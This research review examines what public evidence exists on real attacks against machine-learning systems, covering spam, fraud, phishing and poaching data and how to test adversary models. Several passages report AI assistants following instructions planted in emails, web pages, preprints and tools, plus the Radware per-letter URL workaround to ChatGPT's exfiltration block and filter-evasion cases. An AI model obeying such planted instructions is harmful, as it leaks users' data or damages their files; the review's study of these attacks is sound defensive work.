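Facebook has combined such safeguards with machine learning for more than a decade. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla) described an early version that checked activity on the site in real time. Facebook (2015) explained the economic reasoning at a meeting of companies that fight spam. Spammers abandon unprofitable campaigns, so Facebook raised their costs by making developer accounts scarce and requiring extra verification, and reduced their profits by detecting campaigns faster. One of its engineering managers said that changing the product was often better than building a spam classifier.

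By the early 2020s, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook's spam detection had four layers. The top layers stop attacks that depend on volume, such as sending thousands of variations to see which get through. Every layer mixes machine learning with other techniques, and deep learning is most useful in the bottom layer, which few events reach. The system combines results from several layers and doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer who loses an account may not know which action led to its detection, making it harder to learn from the failure.

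*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that Facebook built to detect abusive accounts that had got past its other defences. Its designers avoided information that an attacker can easily control. A spammer decides how many friend requests his own account sends, but not how many his friends send. The classifier uses more than 20,000 such indirect features, drawn from an account's friends, groups, devices and internet addresses. Choosing these features requires judging what attackers can easily change, which is part of a threat model, but not predicting what they will do.

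Over a month, abusive accounts averaged 3.8% of accounts on Facebook. Xu and colleagues estimate that the figure would have been 5.2% without the classifier, a reduction of 27%. They got the 5.2% by adding the accounts that the classifier caught to those that remained. It may be too high, because spammers who replace lost accounts would have opened fewer new ones if Facebook had left the old ones alone.

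They also checked whether attackers were adapting. Facebook reports that attackers had got around earlier detection systems within hours. If they were getting around this one, the share of abusive accounts would rise, or the classifier would catch fewer of them relative to other systems. Neither happened during the month, and the share of flagged accounts that were abusive stayed at or above 97%. This is good evidence against quick adaptation, though not against slower kinds, and it comes from the company that built the system.

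The check depended on people labelling 20,000 randomly chosen accounts every day, which makes the daily estimate of abuse accurate to within about 0.3 percentage points. A company that could label only 300 accounts a day would have a margin of about 2.2 points, so comparing one day with the next wouldn't reliably detect a change as large as the classifier's whole effect. It would have to pool several weeks of labels, and attackers might have adapted again by then.

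Layers of defence work less well when attackers can run their own copy of the model. Raff and colleagues describe an attack on Cylance, an antivirus product that used machine learning. Anyone could get a copy, work out which pieces of text made it treat a program as safe, and add them to a malicious file. The company could not see or limit these attempts. Even Raff and colleagues consider robust training one of the few workable defences in this case.

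## What public data on attacks exist and why they are scarce

Facebook could check whether spammers were adapting because it had people label 20,000 accounts every day. Academics and public bodies have to rely on what companies, journalists and security researchers publish. At the end of 2026, that includes several incident databases, a growing number of threat reports and a few sets of payment records. These sources are fairly good evidence of what attackers can do, but they rarely show how often attackers try it, and hardly ever show how attackers adapted after a defender changed its methods.

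### Databases built from news reports

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the press. By September 2026 its numbering had reached 1677. Many entries involve no attacker. For example, Incident 1677 concerns gas turbines that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly ran without a permit to power a data centre. Other such entries involve self-driving cars.

The database's growth doesn't measure the growth of attacks either. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 108 new entries from November 2025 to January 2026, and a later roundup by Atherton (2026) counted 148 from May to July. That is a 37% increase in half a year, but the editors add entries after the events, sometimes long after, and some entries come from working through old reports. The later batch includes a concentrated collection of reports from Kosovo, which reflects the editors'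 work that summer more than any change in AI incidents.

The OECD runs a larger monitor that draws on news articles and held about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. A modeller can use either collection to show that a kind of attack has happened at least once, but not to estimate an attack rate, because an attack appears only if someone notices it and a journalist reports it.

### What MITRE has recorded

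MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, keeps a more specialised catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) contains 68 case studies. Fifty are exercises, in which researchers or red teams did the attacking, and 18 are incidents. In one of the incidents the intruders were also researchers, who found that anyone could register for access to the private code of Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company. That leaves 17 apparently malicious cases, which break down roughly like this:

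| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Fooling, or trying to fool, a model that checks faces, web pages or software | 5 |
| Corrupting the data a model learns from | 2 |
| Copying a model | 1 |
| Break-ins, malicious software and misuse of AI services | 9 |

Only two of the first five have a known loss, and both were attacks on face checks. In Shanghai, two people got past a tax office's face check and collected $77 million with false invoices. They bought photographs and identity details on a black market, used software to turn the photographs into videos with blinking eyes, and fed the videos to the face check through customised cheap phones. In California, one man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims and received at least $3.4 million. He wore wigs in his selfies to match the photographs on forged driving licences.

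There is less evidence of harm from the other three. Criminals sold a tool for faking identity checks, but MITRE describes only how a buyer could use it and doesn't report a particular theft. A malware prototype contained text instructing AI systems to report that it was harmless, but this didn't work on the models researchers tried. Phishing pages with altered logos got past one part of a commercial detector, but other parts caught them.

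A modeller can use these records to test assumptions about attackers' abilities. The Shanghai case shows what two fraudsters needed and in what order they used it, but not what they paid, so it can't be used to test assumptions about costs. The California case is one of the few with a count of attempts as well as successes: officials approved "dozens" of the 180 claims. But it covers one man, and MITRE doesn't describe how he responded to the refusals.

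Attackers' goals are harder to check, because MITRE lists the attacker as unknown in nine of the 17 cases. The case studies also include little about how attackers adapt. In a case from 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to run AI models at other people's expense. MITRE added a year later that the attack was still evolving, but the case study covers only the first report. ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional hacking, is more useful for studying adaptation because it also has entries for attacker groups, so a researcher can follow one group across several campaigns. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) summarises the October 2026 release, whose new campaigns include attacks on US water utilities and a breach of Mexican government systems in which the intruders used AI.

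ATLAS has grown quickly, but most of the case studies added are exercises. Incidents made up 10 of the 33 case studies that MITRE had added by the end of September 2025, and 8 of the 35 added since. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones, which should help readers exclude untried techniques.

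The newer entries also show how far exercises can differ from crime. In more than half of the 27 new exercises, researchers planted instructions in an email, document, web page or tool, and an AI assistant followed them. Only two of the eight new incidents involved planted instructions for someone else's AI system, and both attacks failed. One was the malware prototype. In the other, an intruder added code to an Amazon programming tool that would have told an AI agent to delete users' files, but a syntax error stopped it from running. These failures are weak evidence that criminals are bad at such attacks, because someone whose assistant quietly forwards a private document has little reason to report anything.

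### Threat reports from AI developers

AI developers see attacks that outsiders don't, and since 2025 several have published regular accounts of them. Anthropic's reports from 2026 contain the best public evidence of attackers adapting, such as Zhipu's move to other models after safeguards spoiled its copying. A few reports also include failed attacks. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them.

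A modeller could use Zhipu's move to support the assumption that copiers compare the safeguards of several models. To estimate λ, which measures how reliably attackers choose, the modeller would also need to know which models each copier considered, what each was worth to them, and how many copiers chose each model or gave up. Anthropic publishes the striking cases but not the logs behind them.

The same evidence can also appear in two places. The ATLAS entry for the three copying campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 cites only Anthropic's announcement, so the entry and the announcement are a single source.

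### Hostile instructions on the open web

One kind of attack that outsiders can collect themselves is instructions hidden in web pages. Attackers hide them in white lettering, for instance, because an AI assistant that reads the page may obey them as if the user had written them. Anyone with a large enough copy of the web can search for them. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia found 17 research preprints with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be favourable, without needing any publisher's logs.

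Such a search gives a lower limit on the number of planted instructions, because it finds only the wordings searched for, and a website can show one version of a page to AI assistants and another to everyone else. Some of the hits will be jokes or researchers' tests. The count also doesn't show how many assistants read or followed the instructions, so it can test a prediction about what attackers write, but not one about how much damage they do.

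More usefully, repeated searches could measure how attackers adapt. OpenAI once stopped ChatGPT from building web addresses that could carry stolen data out. According to MITRE, researchers at the security company Radware got around this by supplying a ready-made address for each letter and telling ChatGPT to open them one at a time. If lists of such addresses were absent from the web before OpenAI's change and common a few months later, while other planted instructions stayed about as frequent, that would be good evidence that attackers had responded to the change. An academic could look for this pattern in archived copies of the web.

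### Eight supposedly real attacks

Published claims that an attack is "real-world" need checking before anyone uses them as data. Raff and colleagues reviewed a set of them. They counted an attack as real if it took place outside academia, against an organisation that didn't want it, and with malicious intent. They started mainly from MITRE's case studies, and removed any that had no other detailed reference or that relied only on human effort. They then added some well-known papers whose attacks were described as practical. Eight cases remained. They gave six possible reasons for discounting a case:

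- the attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal;
- the attack wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wants;
- the defender could have largely prevented it with techniques from outside machine learning;
- it took place in a purely academic setting, with tidy data and no surrounding system;
- academics carried it out realistically, perhaps on a live system, but without malice, and it isn't clear who else would want to;
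- a third party found the weakness and told the victim, who acted on it, so criminals may never have used it.

| Case | Reasons for discounting it |
|---|---|
| Harmless text added to malware to fool Cylance's antivirus | Disclosed to the victim |
| Copying a translation service | Goal not achieved; academic setting; no malice |
| Exposed code and data of a facial-recognition service | Disclosed to the victim |
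| A sticker on a hat that defeats face recognition | Easier route; goal not achieved; academic setting |
| Evading Proofpoint's spam filter | Goal not achieved; disclosed to the victim |
| The Shanghai tax fraud | Other defences available |
| Microsoft's Bing copying Google's search results | None |
| A sound that fools a voice check | Goal not achieved; other defences available; academic setting |

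The review supports the view that documented malicious attacks are rare. Bing is the only case with no reason against counting it, but Microsoft denied copying in the way Google described, and neither side needed machine learning. The Shanghai fraud is the only case in which someone made money by fooling a model.

But Raff and colleagues wanted to know whether companies need robust models, and some of their reasons for discounting cases don't apply to validation. They discount the Shanghai fraud because fingerprints or in-person registration would have stopped it. That is a sensible argument against buying a robust model, but the fraud still happened, and it is the most useful of the eight cases for checking an adversary model.

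Other reasons depend on a guess about the attacker's motives. Researchers copied a translation service for one pair of languages. Raff and colleagues point out that such services support over 100 languages, so a thief would have to repeat the attack more than 5,000 times and might as well build a translator. But a thief who wanted only English and German would not need to repeat the attack.

The filter also removes evidence. Raff and colleagues found no black-box poisoning cases and suggest that such attacks are too difficult, yet ATLAS has two incidents of corrupted data. In one, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to repeat abuse, which the filter excludes because people did it by hand. In the other, somebody flooded the virus-sharing site VirusTotal with mutated copies of a ransomware program, and several security companies began to classify files as ransomware even though most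 of the files wouldn't run. The filter excludes that case because MITRE gives no outside reference for it. It would presumably also exclude the California claimant who wore wigs, since he too worked by hand. A defender who wants to know whether people fool classifiers should still count him, because he did it without any machine learning and took more than $3 million.

### The search for gradient-based attacks

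Apruzzese and colleagues asked a narrower question: whether real attackers compute gradients. At a research seminar in July 2022, people from industry repeatedly remarked that "real attackers guess", whereas attackers in academic papers usually computed gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for attacks that used gradients or inputs specially altered to fool a model. They found none, so they turned to a security company's phishing data. They concluded that they could not yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

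A search like this can easily miss gradient-based attacks. Reporters seldom explain how an attacker chose an alteration, and an investigator who has the altered picture may not be able to tell whether the attacker used gradients or trial and error. The result is therefore stronger evidence that gradient-based attacks weren't causing harm that people noticed than that nobody was using them.

Research in 2026 has not changed the answer. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still reports no concrete evidence that a real attack on network intrusion detection used gradients, but it relies on the 2023 paper for this rather than on a new search. It adds reasons to expect few such attacks. An outsider can't see the detector's gradients or easily query it, and can't freely alter network traffic because the features of traffic are tightly linked. The public record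 of attacks on AI has changed more, and now includes large copying campaigns and instructions written in plain language, neither of which needs gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for cost data in the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted between 2019 and 2021. Eighty-eight were about adversarial machine learning, and 78 of these considered only deep learning. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and those covered only expenses. None measured human effort. Attack papers usually reported the number of queries to the model, and defence papers reported the loss of performance.

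This leaves a large gap, because most adversary models need to know what an attack costs. In Samsinger and colleagues' game, an attack that earns €100 and has a 40% chance of success is worthwhile if an attempt costs €30, but not if it costs €50. Readers can't tell which figure is closer from a paper that reports "500 queries", because the queries might cost a few cents while the week spent preparing them costs a thousand euros.

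### Card-fraud data

Good public data on fraud are also hard to find, even though fraud is much more common than the attacks in ATLAS. The most widely used public set of card payments has 284,807 transactions by European cardholders over two days in September 2013. Of these, 492 (0.17%) were fraudulent. To protect customers and the company, the publishers replaced 28 of the inputs with mathematical mixtures of the original ones, so only the time and amount of each payment are still readable.

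Even 492 frauds can be enough to test an adversary model. If they were independent, a researcher could estimate the share of any one type to within about 4.4 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect the rise in single large payments, from 21% to 50%, that the quantal model predicted for the tighter fraud rule.

Many researchers have trained fraud filters on this set, but it reveals almost nothing about how fraudsters choose, mainly because of what it leaves out. It has no card numbers, even disguised ones, so a researcher can't tell six €100 payments on one stolen card from single payments on six stolen cards. It covers only two days and doesn't record any change to the bank's filter, so a researcher can't compare fraud before and after a change. The transformed inputs probably reflect some of the fraudsters' habits, but outsiders can't tell which ones.

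Companies have much larger datasets. One proprietary set used in research contains about 180 million transactions, over 600 times as many as the public set. If fraud were equally common in both, the proprietary set would include about 311,000 frauds. With consistent card identifiers and the dates of changes to the filter, a researcher could follow individual stolen cards and see what happened after each change. Without those identifiers and dates, the larger set would mostly give more precise estimates of what the public set already shows.

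Public statistics can replace some of the missing data. European payment companies must report their fraud totals to regulators, and the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank publish summaries. These give an outsider a defensible figure for how common successful fraud is for each type of payment. They exclude blocked attempts and don't separate disguised frauds from plain ones, so they can't provide the attack rate *p* used in the break-even formula.

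### Why so few attacks become public

Companies have commercial reasons to keep information about attacks private. A bank that publishes its fraud losses in detail may worry customers and help competitors. Even a company that cooperates with researchers may want to stay anonymous. Apruzzese and colleagues described the source of their phishing data only as a well-known cybersecurity company, and MITRE credited Norton Research Group with the report in a later entry.

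The companies that report attacks aren't a random sample. Security companies, which gain customers when people worry about attacks, reported eight of the 17 apparently malicious cases in ATLAS. The organisation whose product or service was attacked reported six others. Cunningham and Dotter thank five large banks, including JPMorganChase and Lloyds, among the contributors to ATLAS, but no bank is listed as the reporter of an incident.

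European data-protection law also restricts what a bank can do with payment records unless it makes them truly anonymous. Even without a name, a list of someone's payments shows where they shop and travel, and often who they are. The most useful details for studying fraudsters, such as the order of payments on one card and where they took place, are also the ones that most easily identify the card's owner. A cautious bank therefore scrambles everything, as in the public card set.

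Publishing can also help attackers, as two cases in ATLAS show. The researchers who fooled Cylance's antivirus began with the company's public talks and patents, then switched on detailed logging, which showed how the software scored files. Proofpoint's email filter left its scores in message headers. Researchers used these scores to train a copy of the filter, then used the copy to write emails that the real filter let through. Defenders who know of these cases will hesitate to publish logs that include a model's scores. Old logs from a retired filter are less dangerous, though they still show which signals the company looks for.

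Companies don't detect many attacks, so they have no record of them. If a fraudster gets past a fraud filter and nobody complains, the company records the payment as genuine. Intruders exploited exposed computing clusters running Ray, a popular program for AI work, for at least seven months before researchers discovered the attacks. Most companies also weren't looking for attacks on their models, at least a few years ago. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which only six of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

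Unnoticed attacks make the record biased as well as smaller. Suppose, with invented figures, that careful and careless attackers are equally common, but defenders notice 10% of the careful ones and 80% of the careless ones. Careful attackers then make up only 11% of the recorded cases. A modeller who fits λ to those cases will conclude that attackers choose badly, and the resulting defence will be weakest against careful attackers, the ones it most needs to stop. Collecting more records in the same way doesn't reduce this error.

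Finally, few laws require anyone to report that an attacker fooled a model. Rules on data breaches and major computer failures cover some of these events, but they don't cover a fraudster who gets a disguised payment through a filter, because no data has been breached and no system has broken down. When companies do have to report an attack, they usually give the details to a regulator in confidence. They rarely have to report failed attempts, though a modeller needs those to estimate an attacker's chance of success.

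### Routes to better data

Joint studies have produced some of the best evidence so far. Apruzzese and colleagues came from both universities and industry, and large companies contributed to their three case studies. They released screenshots of 100 evasive phishing pages and the submissions to an anti-phishing contest, so other researchers can check some of their conclusions. But in a joint study, the company chooses what to share. Here it supplied pages that its detector was unsure about, which leaves out phishing pages the detector confidently passed. A researcher negotiating such a study should ask for a random sample of all cases, even a small one.

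Incident-sharing schemes spread the risk of embarrassment over many companies. In September 2024 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a company-funded MITRE programme, opened a website where organisations can report attacks on their AI systems (CTID, 2024). MITRE anonymises the reports it shares, which probably brings in cases that companies would otherwise hide. But anonymity also removes the target's identity, which a modeller needs to explain why the attacker chose that target over another. The scheme could preserve much of that information by recording each victim's industry, size and main defences in broad categories.

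Apruzzese and colleagues also recommend bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who find flaws. A bounty gives researchers permission to attack a live system, and the reports are dated. In April 2026, Microsoft's researchers reported through a bounty platform that one of Anthropic's coding tools could leak passwords, and Anthropic fixed the flaw six days later. But bounty hunters are paid for new flaws, so the flaws they look for are poor evidence of what criminals will choose, since criminals can use old ones that still work. The company also decides which reports count as vulnerabilities. When researchers showed that an intruder on a user's computer could take over conversations in three desktop AI applications, Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as informational.

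Companies can release synthetic data without exposing customers. A program generates these data to imitate real records, so they contain whatever behaviour the programmer or the source data put there. If simulated fraudsters choose by quantal response with λ = 1, a researcher who fits the model will recover a λ close to 1. This shows that the fitting method works, but not that real fraudsters behave that way. A bank could make synthetic data more useful by generating them from its own logs and preserving the sequence of payments on each card. The researcher would then have to trust the bank to preserve the right patterns, and could ask it to run the final test on the real records.

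AI developers gave outsiders the fullest access in 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

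These evaluators mainly study how the companies' own models behave, rather than how people attack them. Other researchers can read the reports but can't reanalyse the logs. Still, the terms of access would suit a study of attackers quite well. A bank could let a small team work on its premises with complete fraud records, remove customers' details and current filter rules from the report, and give up any right to suppress the findings. The team would need the date of every change to the filter and a sample of the payments the filter had passed as genuine.

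## Testing a model against recorded attacks

Someone with a bank's fraud logs or a national park's patrol records can use them to test an adversary model. The calculations are simple, but the way defenders collect records makes the results easy to misread.

### From predictions to a score

The modeller starts by writing down what counts as an attack, what options attackers have, and how likely each option is. If the defence will change during the test, each option needs a probability under each defence. It helps to leave a dated copy with someone else, because a modeller who has already seen the outcomes can nearly always find a version of the model that fits them.

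The next step is to split the records by time, fitting the model to earlier attacks and testing it on later ones. A random split would make the test too easy, because one gang's attacks from the same week would end up on both sides and the model could do well by recognising the gang. More history isn't always better. Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, had up to 18 years of records for each of three parks, but trained on three years and tested on the fourth. Older years were a worse guide because parks hire more rangers and the price of illegal wildlife goods changes.

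The modeller should also compare the model with a simple baseline, such as the share of past attacks that went to each option, calculated from the same training years. The modeller should add a small count to every option so that none has a probability of zero. If the adversary model can't forecast attacks better than this baseline, its account of attackers' goals hasn't improved the forecast.

The logarithmic score measures how good the probabilities were. If the model gave probability *q<sub>i</sub>* to the option that attacker *i* actually chose, its score over *n* attacks is

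$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q_i$$

The score is never above zero, and higher is better. When an attacker chooses an option the model gave a 70% probability, that adds −0.36 to the sum, and an option given 30% adds −1.20. Modellers get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. If an attacker chooses an option the model gave zero probability, the score becomes minus infinity. A model of a perfectly rational attacker puts all its probability on the best option, so a single mistake by one attacker rules it out. To be testable in this way, such a model needs some allowance for error, as in quantal response.

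Accuracy is a poor measure of a model when attacks are rare. In the Cambodian park that *Stay Ahead of Poachers* covers, rangers found poaching in only 0.36% of the records, so a model that never predicts an attack would be more than 99% accurate.

### How many attacks are enough

The difference between two models' total scores is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the recorded attacks under one model and their probability under the other. If both models seemed equally likely before the test, that ratio gives the odds in favour of the better-scoring one.

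Suppose attackers have two options. The model gives the first a 70% chance, the baseline gives it 50%, and the model is right. Each attack then raises the logarithm of the odds by an average of

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5} \approx 0.082$$

Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 36 attacks on average. With exactly 36 attacks, the odds would fall short of 20 to 1 slightly more than half the time. A modeller who wants a 90% chance of reaching those odds needs about 95 attacks.

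The number of attacks needed depends heavily on how much the forecasts differ. If the model gives the first option 80% and that probability is correct, about 16 attacks are enough on average. If the model gives 55%, the test takes about 600. These figures assume that attacks are independent, but 36 payments by one gang running one script are closer to a single observation.

The modeller can check the score after every attack without much risk of being misled. If the baseline is right, the odds have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 to 1 in the model's favour. This holds only if the modeller fixed the predictions in advance.

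### Comparing decisions

A better score matters to a defender only if it leads to a better decision. Suppose the defender can protect either the port or the rail depot from the earlier example, worth 10 and 6, and that attackers don't react to protection. Under the model, the average loss per attack is 7 for an unprotected port and 1.8 for an unprotected depot. Under the baseline, the losses are 5 and 3. The defender would protect the port in both cases, so collecting records of 36 attacks to choose between the model and the baseline would waste time.

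If the depot is worth 15, protecting the port is still the best choice under the model, but protecting the depot is best under the baseline. If the model is right, a defender who follows the baseline loses an extra 2.5 per attack. A modeller can do this calculation before collecting any data, and doesn't need to score the forecasts if both lead to the same decision.

The comparison should use recorded attacks, not the model's own forecasts. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* plans patrols that avoid places where its forecasts are uncertain, and reports that this increases snare detection by an average of 30%. But it scored both these patrols and the ones it compared them with using its own forecasts, with the same penalty for uncertainty that it had used to design the cautious patrols, so the 30% is not a count of extra snares found.

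### Why the records can mislead

Defenders record only the attacks they detect, and the ones they miss may be very different. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, studies ten months of phishing emails at five companies. The collection contains only emails that got past the companies' filters and were then reported by a recipient. Emails that fooled their recipients are mostly missing, so a modeller who used this collection would underestimate how well phishers deceive people.

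Defenders can correct for missed attacks if they know how hard they looked. Suppose poachers set snares in 40% of the cells of a rarely patrolled area, where rangers find 10% of them, and in 10% of the cells of a well-patrolled area, where rangers find 60%. Rangers will record poaching in 4% of the cells in the first area and 6% in the second, so a frequency baseline will wrongly rank the second area as more heavily poached. Dividing by the detection rates gives the right order, but the modeller needs independent evidence of those rates. Without it, the modeller can't tell from the records whether an area has many snares that are hard to find or a few that are easy to find.

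The records also reflect the defence in force at the time, so a few days of records after a change in the defence can be more useful than years of records before it. In the fraud example from the first section, the quantal model and the fixed-mix forecast give identical probabilities under the old rule, so no number of frauds committed under that rule could distinguish them. Their forecasts differ widely under the tighter rule. If the quantal model is right, about eight frauds under the tighter rule are enough, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favour.

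To use such changes, the modeller has to know what the defence was at each point, and often nobody recorded it. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015) had to estimate the rangers' patrol strategy from records of where they had been. The same problem limits the comparison of decisions, because when attackers react, records can show the losses under a different defence only if somebody used that defence.

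Finally, a forecast can change the behaviour it predicts. If poachers read that a valley is high-risk, they may expect patrols there and go elsewhere, so a forecast that was initially right then fails. Rangers who believe the forecast may also search the valley more thoroughly and find more snares, which makes even a worthless forecast look good. The modeller can avoid both problems by keeping the forecasts from attackers and from the people who collect the records until the test is over.

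### Poaching in Uganda

Behavioural game models had predicted volunteers' choices fairly well in the laboratory. Kar, Ford and colleagues (2017), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, tested one on real attacks, using 13 years of ranger records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. They divided the park into 2,522 cells of one square kilometre each.

The game model, CAPTURE, belongs to the same family as quantal response. It calculates the chance that poachers attack a cell from a weighted sum of features such as animal density and distance to water, together with patrol coverage and whether poachers attacked the cell in the previous period. A second formula gives the chance that rangers find the attack. The competing model, INTERCEPT, combines the predictions of five decision trees by vote. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a cell and does not model what poachers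 want.

Kar and colleagues trained the models on records from 2003 to 2013 and tested them on 2014, then added 2014 to the training data and tested them on 2015.

| Test year | Model | Share of flagged cells with attacks | Share of attacked cells flagged | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Flag every cell | 3% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2014 | CAPTURE | 25% | 39% | 3.52 |
| 2014 | INTERCEPT | 37% | 45% | 5.83 |
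| 2015 | Flag every cell | 7% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2015 | CAPTURE | 13% | 63% | 1.08 |
| 2015 | INTERCEPT | 63% | 41% | 3.46 |

The combined score is the square of the share of attacked cells flagged, divided by the share of all cells flagged. It suits records with missed attacks because it rewards a model for finding the recorded attacks without flagging the whole park. These figures imply that in 2015 CAPTURE flagged about 37% of the cells and INTERCEPT about 5%. CAPTURE also used current patrol coverage, which poachers may not know. A more realistic version that used the previous period's patrols scored 0.87 in 2015, while flagging every cell would have scored 1.

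CAPTURE sometimes predicted that attacks were nearly certain across 80% of the park. Kar and colleagues think this happened because the fitting procedure favored accurate predictions of what rangers would find, even if the estimates of where poachers attacked were poor. The model could match the same finds by assuming many attacks and a low chance of detection. The poor result is therefore evidence against this way of fitting the model, but only weak evidence about whether poachers weigh risks against rewards.

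The comparison has other weaknesses. To turn CAPTURE's probabilities into yes-or-no predictions, Kar and colleagues flagged every cell at or above the average probability, and CAPTURE might have done better with a different cut-off. INTERCEPT still led on the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a single cut-off. For predicting what rangers would find, it scored 0.45 against CAPTURE's 0.33 in 2014, and 0.49 against 0.29 in 2015. The simple baselines flagged every cell or guessed at random, and both are easier to beat than a map of where rangers had found snares before.

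Kar and colleagues also tried 193 versions of 41 models and compared voting rules on the 2015 test data. Some of the winner's lead is probably luck. Even if a baseline is exactly right, as many as nine or ten of 193 rivals could be expected to beat it by 20 to 1 at some point.

They also removed about 10% of the test data. In these cases, a cell had the same features and level of patrolling as one in the training data, but only one of the two had a recorded attack. Such contradictions can occur because snares were missed or because poachers moved. Removing these cases may therefore have discarded some of the evidence that poachers adapt, which would favour a model that assumes they don't.

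Rangers then spent a month patrolling two previously rarely visited areas that INTERCEPT had flagged. They found 25 signs of illegal activity, including a poached elephant and a roll of elephant snares, compared with a historical average of 2.3 a month. But 19 of the 25 were signs of trespassing, such as litter and ashes. Excluding trespassing, they found 6 signs, compared with a historical average of 2.1 a month. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* calls the results inconclusive because the test had no control group.

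### Later field tests

*Stay Ahead of Poachers* reports better-designed tests in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. The researchers chose areas with few past patrols and classed them as high, medium or low risk, but didn't tell the rangers which was which. The forecasts combined many simpler statistical models, and the inputs included past patrol coverage. The table combines both rounds at Murchison Falls and shows the first round at Srepok.

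| Park | Forecast risk | Cells patrolled | Cells with signs of poaching | Distance covered per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls | High | 54 | 23 (43%) | 5.0 km |
| Murchison Falls | Medium | 55 | 12 (22%) | 2.1 km |
| Murchison Falls | Low | 23 | 3 (13%) | 2.5 km |
| Srepok | High | 42 | 14 (33%) | 2.5 km |
| Srepok | Medium | 40 | 5 (13%) | 2.8 km |
| Srepok | Low | 36 | 0 (0%) | 2.3 km |

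At Murchison Falls, rangers covered more than twice as much ground in each high-risk cell as in each medium-risk one, even though they didn't know the forecasts. They found signs of poaching in one cell for every 11.7 km in the high-risk areas and every 9.6 km in the medium-risk areas. So they may have found poaching in a larger share of high-risk cells because they searched those cells more thoroughly. The Srepok result is more convincing because rangers covered about the same distance per cell in all three risk groups. In the second round there, they found poaching in 7 of 22 high-risk cells and 2 of 25 medium-risk cells.

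These tests show that a statistical model can forecast poaching in places where rangers have seldom looked. They don't show how poachers respond to patrols. Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020), in *Game Theory on the Ground*, studied that using records from the two Ugandan parks from 2010 to 2016. They modelled the chance of finding poaching in a cell as

$$P(\text{poaching found}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i + \beta c + \gamma h)}}$$

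where *a<sub>i</sub>* is the attractiveness of cell *i* to poachers, *c* is current patrol effort and *h* is past patrol effort. Including current effort matters because rangers who search more find more. An earlier thesis by Benjamin Ford had found less poaching where rangers had cut back from high to low effort, but they may simply have missed more snares.

The estimate of γ was negative in both parks and over every period tested. An increase of one standard deviation in past patrolling reduced the odds of finding poaching by 4% to 26%, and the effect was largest in comparisons of whole years. This is fairly good evidence that patrols deter poachers, although rangers don't choose their routes at random.

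Poachers probably learn about patrols mainly by losing snares. Of 89,491 patrol observations in Queen Elizabeth National Park, only 111 were direct encounters with poachers. Consistent with this, *Game Theory on the Ground* finds that past discoveries of poaching have a stronger deterrent effect than the distance rangers walked. Part of that effect may be regression to the mean, because a cell with unusually many discoveries one year tends to have fewer the next, even if nobody is deterred.

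*Game Theory on the Ground* also concludes, on weaker evidence, that poachers move to neighbouring cells. Poaching was more likely in a cell if rangers had recently found poaching nearby, but this could also mean that the whole area had become more popular with poachers.

Poachers therefore seem to be somewhat strategic, but rangers may not need a game-theoretic model of the poachers' goals. A statistical model can learn from the records how poaching changes after patrols, as long as past patrol effort is one of its inputs. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes a patrol planner that uses such a model to predict the probability that rangers will find a snare, given a proposed level of patrolling.

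This approach is less reliable when the proposed patrols are very different from past ones. The number of rangers at Srepok more than doubled between 2016 and 2018, so records from the earlier period may be a poor guide to how poachers respond to the larger force. An account of what poachers want could be more useful in that case, but none of these field tests compared the two approaches after such a change.

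### Phishing pages that confused a detector

The phishing study by Apruzzese and colleagues shows how much a finding can depend on which attacks the researchers see. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how a security company's phishing detector sorts pages. The detector compares each page with the genuine websites of well-known brands. It classes the page as phishing if its confidence that the page imitates one of them is high, and treats the page as harmless if its confidence is low. Pages in between reach the user but also go into a queue for staff to check.

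The roughly 9,000 pages from July 2022 were in this middle group, so they exclude pages that evaded the detector completely. Apruzzese and colleagues found old tricks, and no sign that attackers used gradients, in a small subset of the minority of pages that resembled the training data.

If the 100 evasive pages they released were a random sample of that minority, and none used gradients, the 3/*n* rule for audits would put the share of gradient-based attacks in that minority below about 3%. This limit assumes that an investigator could recognise such an attack from the page, and it applies only to pages the detector was unsure about. A page changed just enough to avoid being blocked may well end up in the queue, but one changed further will not.

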